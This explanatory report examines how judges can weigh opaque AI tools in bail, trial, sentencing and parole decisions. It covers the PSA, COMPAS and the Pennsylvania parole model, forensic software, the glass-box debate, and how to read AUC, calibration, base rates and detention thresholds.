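# How judges can decide when to rely on opaque AI tools in cases affecting liberty or life

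## The AI tools that reach judges, and what is at stake

A judge in a criminal case may decide whether an accused person waits for trial at home or in jail, what evidence a jury hears, how long a convicted person stays in prison and, in some countries, whether that person is executed. Software can now contribute to all of these decisions. Some of it is decades old and amounts to a points table, while newer tools run on the language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and reached the courts only in the last few years. *AI in Criminal Justice* (Astrachan, Kharel and colleagues, 2026) describes vendors who market such systems directly to practitioners, many of whom lack the time and expertise to evaluate them.

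The difficulty is greatest when the tool is opaque (a "black box"), meaning that the judge and the parties cannot inspect or follow how it gets from input to output, either because a company keeps this secret or because people cannot understand the calculation. The judge nearly always receives the output as decision support and keeps the legal power to decide, but how much weight to give the output remains an open question.

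UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, uses the term "judicial operators" for everyone who works in the justice system, including prosecutors, lawyers and court staff. Many of them use the same tools, but this report focuses on judges because they must answer for the orders they issue.

### Risk scores, forensic software and generative assistants

A risk score is a number or category estimating how likely a person is to miss court, face rearrest or reoffend. It comes from a model, a rule that turns facts about a person (the inputs) into an estimate. Developers usually build the rule from training data, which are records of past cases with known outcomes. They try many versions of the rule on those records and keep the one whose estimates come closest to what happened.

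Courts in many parts of the United States use the Public Safety Assessment, or PSA, when deciding bail. It is a convenient example because its makers publish how it works. The philanthropic funder Arnold Ventures created the tool in 2013. According to APPR, the initiative that now supports courts using it, the developers gathered 1.5 million cases from nearly 300 jurisdictions but could analyse only about half of them. The PSA uses nine inputs, including age and past failures to appear, to produce scores for three outcomes, which APPR's *How the PSA Works* lists as missing court, a new arrest and a new arrest for a violent crime. Each locality draws up its own matrix, which pairs these scores with conditions of release to produce a recommendation. The recommendation therefore combines a statistical estimate with a local policy on how much risk to tolerate, and a judge may accept one while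 rejecting the other.

Two other instruments, COMPAS and the Level of Service Inventory-Revised (LSI-R), are used mainly at sentencing and after it. COMPAS is a commercial product whose owner, Equivant, releases limited documentation. The LSI-R dates from the 1990s and grew out of clinical psychology. Besides scoring risk, it identifies needs that treatment or support might change. Most tools of this kind are "AI" only in a loose sense. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, reviewed the research and concluded that most instruments in use rely on older statistical methods, with weights that a researcher could in principle write on a card. They found only one working system built on advanced machine learning, at the Pennsylvania Board of Probation and Parole. It uses a "random forest", which combines the predictions of many decision trees.

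Courts routinely use these scores. By March 2026 every US state had some form of pretrial risk assessment, and courts in California, Wisconsin and Florida, among others, used COMPAS, according to the University of Oxford's *United States of America* (2026), an entry in its atlas of AI in criminal justice. Researchers also continue to check risk assessment tools locally. JSP's *Validating the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in Multnomah County* (2026) tested the PSA in Oregon, and UNM Institute for Social Research's *Statewide Validation of the Public Safety Assessment (PSA) in New Mexico* warns against using PSA scores in place of case-by-case judgment.

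Unlike risk scores, which predict what a person may do, forensic software is used to help establish what someone has already done. When a swab from a weapon carries DNA from several people, an analyst may be unable to separate the profiles by eye. DNA mixture software calculates how much more probable the observed mixture is if the suspect contributed to it than if the suspect did not. Face recognition software converts a face in an image into a set of measurements and searches a database for similar ones. The FBI's system searches more than 67 million arrest photos. FBI examiners must review the results by hand, and agency policies forbid treating a match as sole proof of identity.

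Some products come without such limits. Cybercheck, which searches public online data to link a person's digital traces to a crime scene, has featured in nearly 8,000 cases across 40 states. According to the University of Oxford entry, Cybercheck's founder told an Ohio homicide trial that its conclusions were 98.2% accurate, but gave no source for the figure. Without a source, a judge has only the founder's word for the tool's accuracy.

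Generative assistants, the newest type of AI tool to reach judges, use a language model to research, summarise or draft text. They write fluently on almost any legal question but sometimes invent cases or facts. Courts in several countries are trying them out. In July 2026, India's government told parliament that a legal research assistant for judges was in pilot testing, according to *AI Tool for Judges Undergoes Pilot Tests* (IANS, 2026). Judges in Pakistan have taken part in a trial of an assistant called JudgeGPT.

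The California pilot shows how such a tool may move towards cases about liberty. In February 2026 the Los Angeles County Superior Court began testing an "AI clerk" from the company Learned Hand, which combines models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. CalMatters obtained a copy of the contract, worth roughly $314,000, for its article *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Six judges and their research attorneys were using the tool, mainly in civil cases, for research, summaries and help with tentative rulings. But the contract also permits its use on criminal motions to suppress evidence and on motions by convicted people for relief from a conviction or sentence. In Riverside County, where seven attorneys had access under a $10,000 agreement, court officials suggested that any criminal work should start with the cases that have the largest paper records, such as death penalty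 petitions and parole revocation.

The Los Angeles court told CalMatters that it was testing the tool only on motions that judges had already decided, and that real deployment was months if not years away. The contract, however, allows tests on live cases. Learned Hand's founder, Shlomo Klapper, concedes that the product may be biased but argues that its advantage over a human is that people can test it. This argument is reasonable, but it needs test results to support it, and the company had published none as of May 2026.

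In England and Wales, the plans are more recent and the stated limits are firmer. On 9 June 2026 the Lord Chancellor, David Lammy, announced AI legal assistants for the Crown Court, which tries the most serious criminal cases. According to the UK government's *AI tech ambition to deliver smarter justice for victims*, the assistants would do research and case analysis and would first be tested in controlled settings, while a separate tool would help judges schedule hearings. The plans are a response to delays in the Crown Court, where the backlog was 80,200 cases at the end of 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Lammy announces AI legal assistants for Crown Courts at London Tech Week* (2026). New Law Journal's *Artificial intelligence roll-out to tackle Crown Court delays* (2026) noted that the assistants did not yet exist when ministers announced them.

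The Lady Chief Justice, who heads the judiciary, told the Law Gazette that the aim was "AI doing the laundry so that judges can do the art". The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, adopted in October 2026, commits judges to tools that support their decisions without replacing them. As Scottish Legal News' *England* reported, it bars AI from determining outcomes or displacing a judge's assessment of the evidence, while pilots have tested AI on summaries, chronologies and document analysis. But a chronology of a disputed night can also affect how a judge assesses the evidence, because whoever prepares it chooses which events to include, and a judge short of time may not look for the ones left out.

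### False positives and false negatives

All three families of tools make two kinds of mistakes. A tool produces a false positive when it wrongly flags someone, either by rating as high risk a person who would not have offended or by matching an innocent person to a crime scene. It produces a false negative when it misses someone, either by rating as low risk a person who goes on to offend or by failing to match the real culprit.

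Developers can trade false positives for false negatives but cannot remove both. A risk model outputs a probability, and somebody has to choose the threshold at which that probability counts as "high risk". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a court scores 100 defendants, of whom 20 would commit a new crime if released. At a high threshold, the tool flags 30 people, 12 of them correctly, with 18 false positives and 8 false negatives. At a lower threshold, it flags 50 people, 16 of them correctly, with 34 false positives and 4 false negatives. If the judge detains everyone flagged, the lower threshold prevents crimes by four more people and jails sixteen more who would have committed none. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the choice of threshold normative rather than empirical, and this seems right. Someone makes that choice before the judge sees the score, and the judge may not know who made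 it or why.

Wrongly releasing a defendant is also easier to discover than wrongly detaining one. If a released defendant kills someone, the public learns of it, and often learns the judge's name. But no event reveals that a detained defendant would have returned to court and harmed nobody. The PSA's developers had the same problem with their data. They could not use cases in which courts had detained the defendant, because a person in jail has no chance to miss a hearing. A judge who learns only from visible errors will tend to detain more defendants over time.

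### Advice the court obtains and evidence a party offers

American law treats an AI tool's output very differently depending on whether it reaches the judge as evidence or as advice. A party offers evidence to prove its case, while the court obtains advice for itself, as when a pretrial office scores a defendant or a research attorney asks an AI assistant for a memo.

Rule 702 sets the reliability test for expert evidence at a federal trial. The party offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the court or jury, rests on sufficient facts or data, comes from reliable principles and methods, and reflects a reliable application of them to the case (text as amended in 2023, reproduced by the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces). An expert who relies on AI must meet this test, but there is a gap when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence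 Rules (2026), which drafts changes to the federal rules, gives the example of a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face recognition system and has no idea how it works. In a starker example, the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was the perpetrator (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law’s AI Problem*, 2026).

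The committee had proposed a new Rule 707 to apply the same reliability test to AI output offered without an expert. In May 2026, after mixed public comment, it declined to advance the rule and redrafted it to ordinarily require a party to call an expert and give notice. By November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as close to shelving the project.

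Tools that advise judges do not have to pass the Rule 702 test. Federal Rule 1101(d), set out in the University of Iowa's *Article XI. Miscellaneous Rules (Rules 1101-1103)*, exempts bail, sentencing, warrants and the revocation of probation from nearly all the evidence rules. States have similar exemptions, such as the one in the Minnesota Legislature's *Rule 1101. Rules Applicable*. The exemption depends on the stage of the case, not on who brings the tool, so it also covers the output of SentencingStats, software that some federal defenders use to argue for shorter sentences. Courts therefore screen a DNA result at trial far more strictly than a risk score that may keep the same person in jail for months before the trial.

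Judges may use generative AI in chambers without anyone noticing. The Los Angeles and Riverside courts require disclosure only when generative AI has written an entire document, so a judge could adopt most of an AI draft without disclosing it. Judges also encounter AI text in the parties' legal arguments. Johnson (2026), in *AI led to mistakes in Nevada County criminal cases*, reported that a California appeal court had decided to appoint a judge to investigate AI-based errors in four criminal cases in which prosecutors had used the technology.

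### One defendant, from arrest to parole

Suppose a man robs a shop in an American state that has the death penalty, and shoots the clerk. Police run the camera footage through face recognition, pick a name from the list of candidates and ask a judge for an arrest warrant. If the match is wrong, an innocent man goes to jail and the gunman stays free, which puts the public at risk.

At the bail hearing, the clerk is alive in hospital, the charge is armed robbery, and the judge has a PSA score. A man who would have returned to court may lose his job and his home if the judge detains him, and detention gives him a reason to plead guilty just to get out. If the judge releases a dangerous man, he may kill a stranger.

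The clerk dies, and prosecutors charge murder. The defence asks the judge to exclude the gun because police searched the man's car unlawfully. If Los Angeles or a similar court extended its pilot, a generative assistant could summarise the papers on this motion or draft a ruling. A memo that misstates the law could lead the judge to admit evidence the jury should never see, or to exclude evidence that would convict a killer. Nathan Hochman, the Los Angeles County District Attorney, told CalMatters he feared that an error could mean someone is in prison who should not be there, or someone guilty "gets off".

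At trial the prosecution offers a DNA mixture result from the gun, and the judge decides whether the jury may hear it. A false positive can lead to a wrongful conviction, and so can a false negative if the software misses the DNA of the man who really fired the gun.

At sentencing, a judge deciding on a prison term may read an LSI-R or COMPAS score in the probation officer's report, and an inflated score can add years. In capital cases, some states ask the jury to consider whether the defendant would be dangerous in the future. A court can release and compensate a wrongly convicted prisoner, but not one the state has executed. Petitions after conviction exist to catch such mistakes, but they come with enormous records, which is why Riverside officials considered using an AI clerk for them. If the AI's summary omits the one laboratory note that undermines the DNA result, and nobody reads the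 original, the court will miss the mistake at the last check before an execution.

If the man instead receives a prison term with the possibility of parole, a parole board may consult a model such as Pennsylvania's. Board members are usually not judges, though in California a judge decides whether to send a parolee back to prison. By the time the board considers his case, the man may be decades older than he was at the time of the robbery, but much of what the score is based on, such as his past offences, cannot improve. An inaccurate score can lead the board to keep him in prison for years after he has stopped being dangerous, or to release him when he will kill again.

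## What makes a tool opaque

Opacity depends on the judge as well as the tool, since a statistician may easily understand a formula that baffles a lawyer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) likewise says that people may be able to understand an AI system in principle but not in practice.

The remedy for a tool's opacity depends on the cause. Jenna Burrell's *How the machine thinks* (2016) distinguished three causes, and later writers still use her division. A company or agency may keep the method secret, the computation may be too complex for anyone to follow, or a reader may have access to the method but lack the training to understand it.

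### Secrecy, complexity and lack of training

A developer can keep a tool secret by withholding its formula, training data or test data. *Data over dialogue* (2025) calls this "intentional concealment". The remedy is disclosure. A court system can demand it in its contract, a legislature can require it, or a judge can order it. Secrecy sometimes hides errors that are easy to fix. Garrett and Rudin (2024), in *The Right to a Glass Box*, describe simple mathematical mistakes in the statistics behind the FBI's DNA match calculations. The mistakes lasted more than fifteen years because the FBI had not published the statistics, so outside lawyers and researchers could not check them.

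A tool can be opaque even when its formula is public, if the judge lacks the training to know what a weight or a probability means. A course can solve this, or an expert can explain the formula in court. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024), drawing on the legal scholar Simon Chesterman, recommends using experts when expertise can overcome the opacity. It contrasts this kind of opacity with "natural" opacity, which is inherent in some neural networks. Neural networks are models made of many layers of small calculations, with millions or billions of adjustable numbers.

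Technical training does not solve the problem of complexity, because even the people who built the model cannot follow it. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) notes that even full access to the process by which a neural network learns does not make that process comprehensible. The remedy is to replace the tool with an interpretable model (a "glass box"), which is simple enough for a person to trace how each input led to the output. If no such model works well enough, a court can ask for tests of the opaque tool on cases with known outcomes, which show how often the tool is wrong but not how it reaches its results.

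Training judges therefore removes only the opacity that comes from lack of training, but it can also help them work out why a tool is opaque. A judge can ask whether anyone independent of the developer has seen the whole method. If nobody has, the judge needs disclosure first. If an independent expert has seen it but cannot explain how it produced this particular output, the obstacle is complexity. If the expert can explain the output, the obstacle is the judge's lack of training, and the judge can learn to understand it.

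### How four tools compare

The PSA, the bail tool with nine inputs, is neither secret nor complex. Its developers used logistic regression, a standard method that estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the odds of an outcome. According to a Stanford Law School fact sheet (2019), they tested hundreds of factors, kept the most predictive and rounded the results to make scoring easier. *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), a short guide from Advancing Pretrial Policy & Research (APPR), contains the full scoring tables.

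Suppose the man accused of the shop robbery is 22, has one misdemeanour conviction and missed one court date last year, and a county database wrongly lists an old charge as still pending. The table shows his score for a new arrest with and without that mistake. The last row gives the share of people with each score who were arrested again in the developers' data, as Stanford Law School reports it.

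| Factor | With the mistake | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | 2 | 2 |
| Charge pending at arrest | 3 | 0 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 |
| One missed court date in the past two years | 1 | 1 |
| Total points | 7 | 4 |
| Score on the scale of 1 to 6 | 5 | 3 |
| New criminal activity in the developers' data | 48% | 23% |

The mistake also affects the separate violence flag. A current violent charge (2 points), an earlier conviction (1) and a pending charge (1) add up to 4, the minimum that triggers the flag. A defence lawyer who has the tables can find all this in a few minutes. The judge can also see that the armed robbery charge adds nothing to the new-arrest score. Garrett and Rudin observe that this may surprise judges, who might give the current charge more weight than anything else.

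A judge still needs some training to read the result, since an untrained one might mistake a score of 5 out of 6 for near certainty. Publishing the points also does not guarantee that anyone will check them. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, mention a case where an error in a transparent scoring system contributed to the release of a dangerous man, who committed a murder while on bail.

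COMPAS is opaque mainly because it is secret. Its guide for practitioners gives a formula for the risk of violent reoffending, which multiplies age, age at first arrest and three other measures by weights and adds the results, but the guide leaves out the weights. In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite attempts to reconstruct the model, which suggest that it is close to linear, meaning that each input adds or subtracts a fixed amount per unit. If so, a statistician who had the weights could read it almost as easily as the PSA.

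Rudin and her colleagues tested the published formula on scores from Broward County, Florida. According to the guide, only the two age measures can lower a score, so people with no criminal history before their current arrest should have the lowest possible scores for their age. If the formula is linear, those scores should fall along a straight line. Instead, the lowest general scores fell by about 0.056 points per year of age up to 33, by 0.032 between 33 and 50, and by 0.021 after that.

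The news organisation ProPublica assumed a linear effect of age when it concluded that COMPAS scores were biased against Black defendants. Rudin and colleagues consider that part of its analysis invalid, but they could not confirm their own reconstruction either, because only the company can.

The company, then called Northpointe and now equivant, replied that the equation in its guide was an informal description and that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to the variables, logic and scoring. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, answered that the "agency" does not include the person being scored. If the company is right, a judge could at least ask the agency for the scoring rules. Published counts of the inputs also differ. Critics have often cited 137, equivant gives six in its *Official Response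 to Science Advances*, and Rudin and colleagues count up to 26 questions behind the violence score alone. Some of the difference may arise because some counts are of single questions and others are of the scales that combine them, but even a well-trained judge has no way to settle it.

Disclosing the Pennsylvania parole model would not make it readable. *An Evaluation of the Impact of Machine Learning Forecasts on Board Decisions* (Berk and Fink, 2016) describes forecasts of "future dangerousness" built with a random forest. By spring 2013, decision makers were receiving the forecasts before parole interviews, according to *Projecting Violent Re-Offending in a Parole Population* (Berk, 2022). A single decision tree is easy to read. It checks, for example, whether the prisoner is under 25, then whether he has a violent conviction, and so on until it reaches a forecast. The forest has hundreds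 of such trees, each grown from a different random sample of past cases. A statistician with the full model could trace any one tree, but could not give a short and accurate account of why the forest as a whole rated a particular prisoner as dangerous.

A generative assistant can be opaque for all three reasons at once. The vendor usually keeps much of the model secret, the computation involves billions of numbers, and few judges have studied how it works. The assistant will write out reasons for any answer if a judge asks, but nothing guarantees that they describe how it reached the answer. A language model produces these reasons the way it produces all its text, piece by piece, each time calculating which words are likely to come next. They may still make the assistant seem the most open of the four tools.

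Suppose an AI assistant recommends detention and explains that the defendant has missed court twice. This may be true and a good legal reason, but the recommendation may have depended on the neighbourhood named in the file. A tester could change the neighbourhood and run the request again. If the recommendation changes but the stated reasons don't, those reasons were not the full explanation. The judge can still check them as a legal argument by reading the cases and the record, but should not treat them as a description of how the model reached its recommendation.

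Garrett and Rudin raise a similar problem with software meant to explain other black boxes after the fact. Different explanation methods regularly disagree about the same model, and their explanations tend to be wrong in borderline cases, where a judge would most need them. Researchers have also run experiments on whether explanations improve people's decisions.

### The case for glass-box AI

Garrett, a law professor, and Rudin, a computer scientist, argue that defendants in criminal cases should have a right to glass-box AI. Their argument rests on four premises:

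1. Criminal cases put liberty and public safety at stake, and no tool predicts perfectly, so the people who use a tool must be able to find its errors.
2. Criminal justice data contain many errors and gaps. Virginia's sentencing commission, for instance, found that 45% of the cases it examined lacked the defendant's gender and 49% of drug cases lacked the type of drug.
3. Judges, lawyers and jurors can find such errors in a glass box, and can see what the output depends on, but they cannot do this with a black box.
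4. Glass-box models are as accurate as black-box models, so requiring them costs nothing in performance.

They conclude that the government should have to justify any use of a black box in a criminal case. They propose a presumption that strong evidence could overcome, and they do not argue that courts must use AI.

The first two premises seem sound, but the third is a little too strong. If an agency discloses the inputs, a defendant can correct a false entry even when the model is a random forest, and the agency can run the model again. But the defendant cannot see in advance which entries matter, or whether the model combines correct facts badly. Checking every input is manageable when there are nine but much harder when there are a hundred.

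Meltzer (2024), in *Why Black Box AI Evidence Should Not Be Allowed in Criminal Cases*, reaches a narrower conclusion using a different argument. Judge Meltzer focuses on evidence from systems too complex for anyone to understand. All AI systems make some mistakes, he argues, and when a black box makes one, nobody can specify how or why. He concludes that courts should exclude such evidence because the party facing a mistaken output cannot meaningfully cross-examine it. This argument does not depend on whether a glass box would be equally accurate.

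Meltzer's example is ResNet-50, a neural network that classifies images. It labelled a picture of a dragonfly on a woven mat as a manhole cover with 99% confidence, apparently because of the cross-hatched background. People can see the mistake at once, but someone who did not know what a dragonfly looked like and asked how the system had reached its answer would have to make sense of 50 million adjustable numbers and 10 billion operations.

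Meltzer is right that a lawyer cannot trace such an error to its source, but the lawyer can still meaningfully challenge the result by showing that the system often fails on blurred images, that nobody tested it on pictures like this one, or that a second system gives a different answer. Lawyers challenge eyewitnesses in much the same way, by asking about the light and the distance, although no witness can retrace how their brain recognised a face. Meltzer's argument is strongest where a court has neither good tests nor an independent way to check the result, as may happen with a complicated DNA mixture.

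### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

The fourth premise of the glass-box argument is the most open to dispute. If black boxes were much more accurate, requiring glass boxes would lead to more wrongful detentions, more crimes by released defendants, or both.

For risk scores based on criminal records, the evidence mostly supports Garrett and Rudin. *In Pursuit of Interpretable, Fair and Accurate Machine Learning* (Wang, Han, Patel and Rudin, 2020) compares interpretable and black-box models built from records in Florida and Kentucky. Several interpretable models predicted reoffending as well as the black boxes and better than COMPAS or the PSA, and some fit in a simple table. Garrett and Rudin cite an even simpler rule that matched COMPAS. It predicts a new arrest within two years for anyone with more than three prior crimes, for men aged 18 to 20, and for people aged 21 to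 23 with two or three prior crimes.

Rudin helped produce much of this research, so results from other groups are especially useful. In *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, a plain logistic regression classified 68% of cases correctly, compared with 65% for COMPAS on the same data. This shows that a readable model can match a secret one, but it is weaker evidence that a readable model can match a complex one. *Accuracy, Fairness, and Interpretability of Machine Learning Criminal Recidivism Models* (2022) compared several methods on data from Georgia. The most accurate was XGBoost, a black box that combines many decision trees. But LASSO, an interpretable method that keeps only the most useful factors in a weighted sum, did better than a neural network and one other black box. A black box may therefore have an advantage in some places, and a court would need to know how large it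 is. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the evidence as mixed on whether machine learning beats older methods in this field.

They suggest that the advantage is small because a criminal record can be reduced to a few facts, such as age, past convictions and pending charges. Complex models help most with data that have very many measurements, such as sound, video or text, where the measurements may interact in complicated ways. Garrett and Rudin add that reoffending depends heavily on chance. When chance limits how well any model can predict, many different models come about equally close to the limit, and at least one of them is likely to be simple.

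*Interpretable Classification Models for Recidivism Prediction* (Zeng, Ustun and Rudin, 2015) found that it is computationally hard to build a model that is both accurate and readable. It also found that many methods performed about equally well, but that two standard methods for producing readable models did worse. A vendor's failure to find an accurate, readable model with standard methods therefore does not prove that none exists. A readable model is also not necessarily accurate.

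These results do not automatically extend to face recognition, DNA analysis or generative assistants. Garrett and Rudin accept that neural networks are currently the best technique for images, sound and large bodies of text. They argue that these networks can still be interpretable, and cite a 2019 system that identified birds as accurately as comparable black boxes. It showed which part of a picture it had matched to which part of a training image, such as the red cap of a woodpecker. This is promising, but identifying a bird in a good photograph is easier than identifying a suspect in poor security footage. The explanation also gives less information than a table of points, because a neural network still calculates how similar the two image parts are.

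DNA mixture software differs again because its input is a laboratory signal, which a short list of facts cannot replace. Garrett and Rudin object mainly that vendors keep the software secret and that its validation is limited. They cite a 2016 report in which the US president's science advisers found adequate validation only for mixtures of up to three people, with the smallest contributor making up at least 20% of the sample. Disclosure and wider testing would address these objections even if the calculation remained hard to follow. Studies of criminal records are almost no help in judging whether a readable system could summarise a file as well as a language model.

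### Tested black boxes and opaque judges

The best reason to use a black box, if it really is more accurate, is that people can know a process is reliable without understanding it. Philosophers call one version of this view computational reliabilism. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026) explains that its proponents Durán and Jongsma think researchers may believe an AI system's results if the process yields trustworthy results most of the time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that police run photos of 1,000 innocent people through two face recognition systems. A readable one wrongly matches 20 of them to a crime, while an opaque one wrongly matches 2. Using the readable system would expose 18 more innocent people to arrest.

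This is a good objection to a complete ban on opaque tools, and it also shows why readability alone is not enough. A judge can see from the PSA's points how a score arose, but only validation can show whether the score predicts anything. However, the objection depends on someone having tested the opaque tool well, on people and conditions like those in the case. Even a tool with good average accuracy can be wrong in a particular case because a birth date was mistyped or a photograph is unlike any in the tests, and the average won't reveal the problem. If a vendor keeps its tool secret and runs all the tests itself, a court has little reason to consider it well tested. The objection is weaker for risk scores, since a readable model can usually be about as accurate and a court can require that it be validated too.

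Another objection is that judges are opaque too. A judge may not know why one defendant seemed more dangerous than another, and researchers can only partly infer a judge's habits from past rulings. Rudin and her colleagues accept much of this, arguing that judges who decide without data make black-box decisions that are more biased and inconsistent than a statistical model's. If that is right, opacity alone is no reason to prefer an unaided judge. But the comparison gives no reason to choose an opaque tool when a readable one performs equally well. Parties can also question a judge's stated reasons on appeal. And a flaw in a widely used tool can affect thousands of cases, while one judge's bad habits affect one courtroom.

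An opaque tool also makes it harder for judges to use their own knowledge of a case. Suppose the robbery defendant has just completed a drug treatment programme, which the score does not take into account. If the judge can see how many points his age and record added, the judge has some basis for weighing the programme against them. With a secret score, as Rudin and colleagues point out, the judge has no common scale for comparing the programme with the score. The judge can ignore the score and decide unaided, or follow it closely, so that whether the defendant goes to jail depends largely on a calculation neither of them understands.

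## What a risk score says about one defendant

A judge who cannot see how a tool works can still check how its past predictions turned out. This takes a few statistics and no mathematics beyond fractions. The statistics show what happened to earlier defendants who received the same label, and "high risk" often means a much lower risk than the phrase suggests.

### Ranking people and estimating probabilities

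Researchers most often report a tool's AUC, short for "area under the curve". The AUC is the chance that the tool gave a randomly chosen person who reoffended a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect tool would have an AUC of 1. A tool with an AUC of 0.70 correctly ranks seven out of ten pairs made up of one person who reoffended and one who did not.

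*Predictive validity of pretrial risk assessments* (Desmarais, Zottola and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 11 studies of six bail tools, including the PSA and COMPAS. The AUCs ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, and the review described the tools' validity as typically "good to excellent". Those labels are generous, since a tool rated "excellent" can still put nearly three pairs in ten in the wrong order. On a common scale, set out in the R Street Institute's *Tools for safe and smart bail system changes*, "good" starts at an AUC of 0.64 and "excellent" at 0.71.

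The results for sentencing tools vary more. In *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing*, Fazel, Burghart and colleagues (2022) looked for validation studies of 11 tools. They found 36 studies covering nearly 600,000 people, but none for two of the tools. In independent studies with more than 500 people, AUCs ranged from 0.57 to 0.75, and those for the LSI-R from 0.58 to 0.69. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give a wider range when small studies are included, from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82. Small studies and studies co-written by a tool's developers typically had higher AUCs, so a judge who receives an AUC should ask who calculated it and how many people were in the study.

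Even a high AUC shows only that the tool ranks people by risk in roughly the right order. If a vendor halved every probability its tool gave, the order and the AUC would stay the same, but the probabilities would be wrong. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives 200 people a 10% risk, about 20 of them will reoffend.

Courts rarely know how well a tool is calibrated, meaning how closely its predicted reoffending rates match the actual rates. Fazel and colleagues found that only two of the 36 studies they reviewed measured calibration, both for Static-99, a tool that estimates the risk of sexual reoffending. In the larger study, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were. They also cite research showing that a tool used in the US federal system was poorly calibrated for women and for the youngest and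 oldest people on probation.

### What "high risk" means among 1,000 defendants

Suppose a court scores 1,000 defendants, of whom 200 will reoffend if released. This 20% share is the base rate. The tool flags 60% of the people who will reoffend as high risk, and 30% of those who will not.

| | Will reoffend | Will not reoffend | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 120 | 240 | 360 |
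| Not flagged | 80 | 560 | 640 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Of the 360 people flagged, 120 (33%) reoffend, compared with 80 (12.5%) of the 640 people not flagged. The flag is informative, since a flagged defendant is more than two and a half times as likely to reoffend as an unflagged one. But two out of three flagged defendants do not reoffend, and 80 of the 200 people who do reoffend were not flagged. A judge who takes "high risk" to mean "will probably reoffend" is mistaken, because here it only means a higher risk than other defendants.

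The tool in this example is about as good as many real ones. Its AUC is 0.65 if ties count as half, which is high enough for the label "good". Its accuracy, the share of all its predictions that are correct, is 68%, but a tool that flagged nobody would be correct for 80% of these defendants. A judge therefore learns little from a vendor's claim of high accuracy without also knowing the base rate.

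A flag is less likely to be right when the event it predicts is rarer. Suppose only 50 of the 1,000 defendants would commit a violent crime, and the tool still flags 60% of those who would and 30% of those who would not. It now flags 30 people who would commit one and 285 who would not, so the flag is right less than 10% of the time. NACDL's *Making Sense of Pretrial Risk Assessments*, a guide from the American association of criminal defence lawyers, reports similar figures for the PSA's violence flag. Between 8.6% and 11% of the people flagged were rearrested for a violent charge within six months of release.

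A better tool has the same problem. *A Static-99R Validation Study on Individuals With Mental Disorders* tested the revised Static-99 in Sweden and found an AUC of 0.79 over five years. At the best cut-off, the tool flagged 72.7% of the people who reoffended and correctly cleared 74.2% of those who did not. But only 25.8% of the people above the cut-off committed another sexual offence. These percentages are consistent with a group of 100 people in which the tool flagged 31, of whom 8 reoffended. The study is small, but the pattern follows from arithmetic. When few people reoffend, even a modest error rate among everyone else produces more false positives than true positives.

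### How high a risk justifies detention

A judge deciding whether to detain a defendant with a 33% chance of reoffending also needs to consider how bad it would be to detain him if he would not reoffend, and how bad it would be to release him if he would.

Let p be the probability that the defendant will commit a new crime if released. Let C1 be the cost of wrongly detaining someone who would have committed none, and C2 the cost of wrongly releasing someone who does commit one. If the judge detains the defendant, the decision is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C1. If the judge releases him, the expected cost is p × C2. Detention has the lower expected cost when

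p × C2 > (1 − p) × C1

Solving for p gives the detention threshold, p*:

p* = C1 / (C1 + C2)

The threshold p* depends only on how bad the judge considers one mistake relative to the other. If the judge considers both equally bad, p* is 50%. The flagged defendants in the example have a 33% risk, so the judge should release them. If the judge considers a wrongful release four times as bad as a wrongful detention, p* is 20%, and the judge should detain the same defendants.

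A judge can also use the formula in reverse to find the ratio implied by a cut-off that a tool's designers have not explained. Detaining people with a 33% risk makes sense only if a wrongful release is at least twice as bad as a wrongful detention. If it is more than seven times as bad, p* falls below 12.5% and the judge should detain the unflagged defendants too. So the flag in this example should change the decision only for a judge whose ratio lies between two and seven. Designers whose tool recommends detention for everyone it flags have taken a position on this ratio, perhaps without noticing. NACDL calls the boundaries between risk categories "somewhat arbitrary".

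The ratio determines whether the database mistake changes the decision about the robbery defendant, whose PSA score meant a 23% rate of new arrests when correct and 48% with the mistake. At a ratio of one to one, the judge would release him on either score, and at four to one, the judge would detain him on either. At two to one, where p* is 33%, the judge would release him on the correct score but detain him on the mistaken one.

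Calibration matters here too, because the formula only works with a true probability. If a tool gives a risk of 33% but overpredicts by a factor of 1.9, as Static-99 did in one study, the real risk is about 17%. A judge with a threshold of 20% would then detain people whose real risk is below it.

The formula treats a bicycle theft and a killing as the same new crime, and it leaves out both alternatives such as supervised release and the harm done by a correct detention. The law may also forbid detention on some grounds, even when the formula favors it. Despite these limits, the formula shows how two judges can agree that a defendant's risk is 33% and disagree about detention. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi similarly suggest that strict and lenient judges may differ in which error they prefer to risk. Better data would not settle this disagreement. A legislature or an appeal court could, but a software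 company has no obvious authority to do so.

### Why rearrest is not the same as crime

The examples so far have assumed that someone knows who reoffended, but validation studies usually count new arrests or convictions, which miss every crime that nobody reports or solves. An arrest also does not prove that the person committed a crime.

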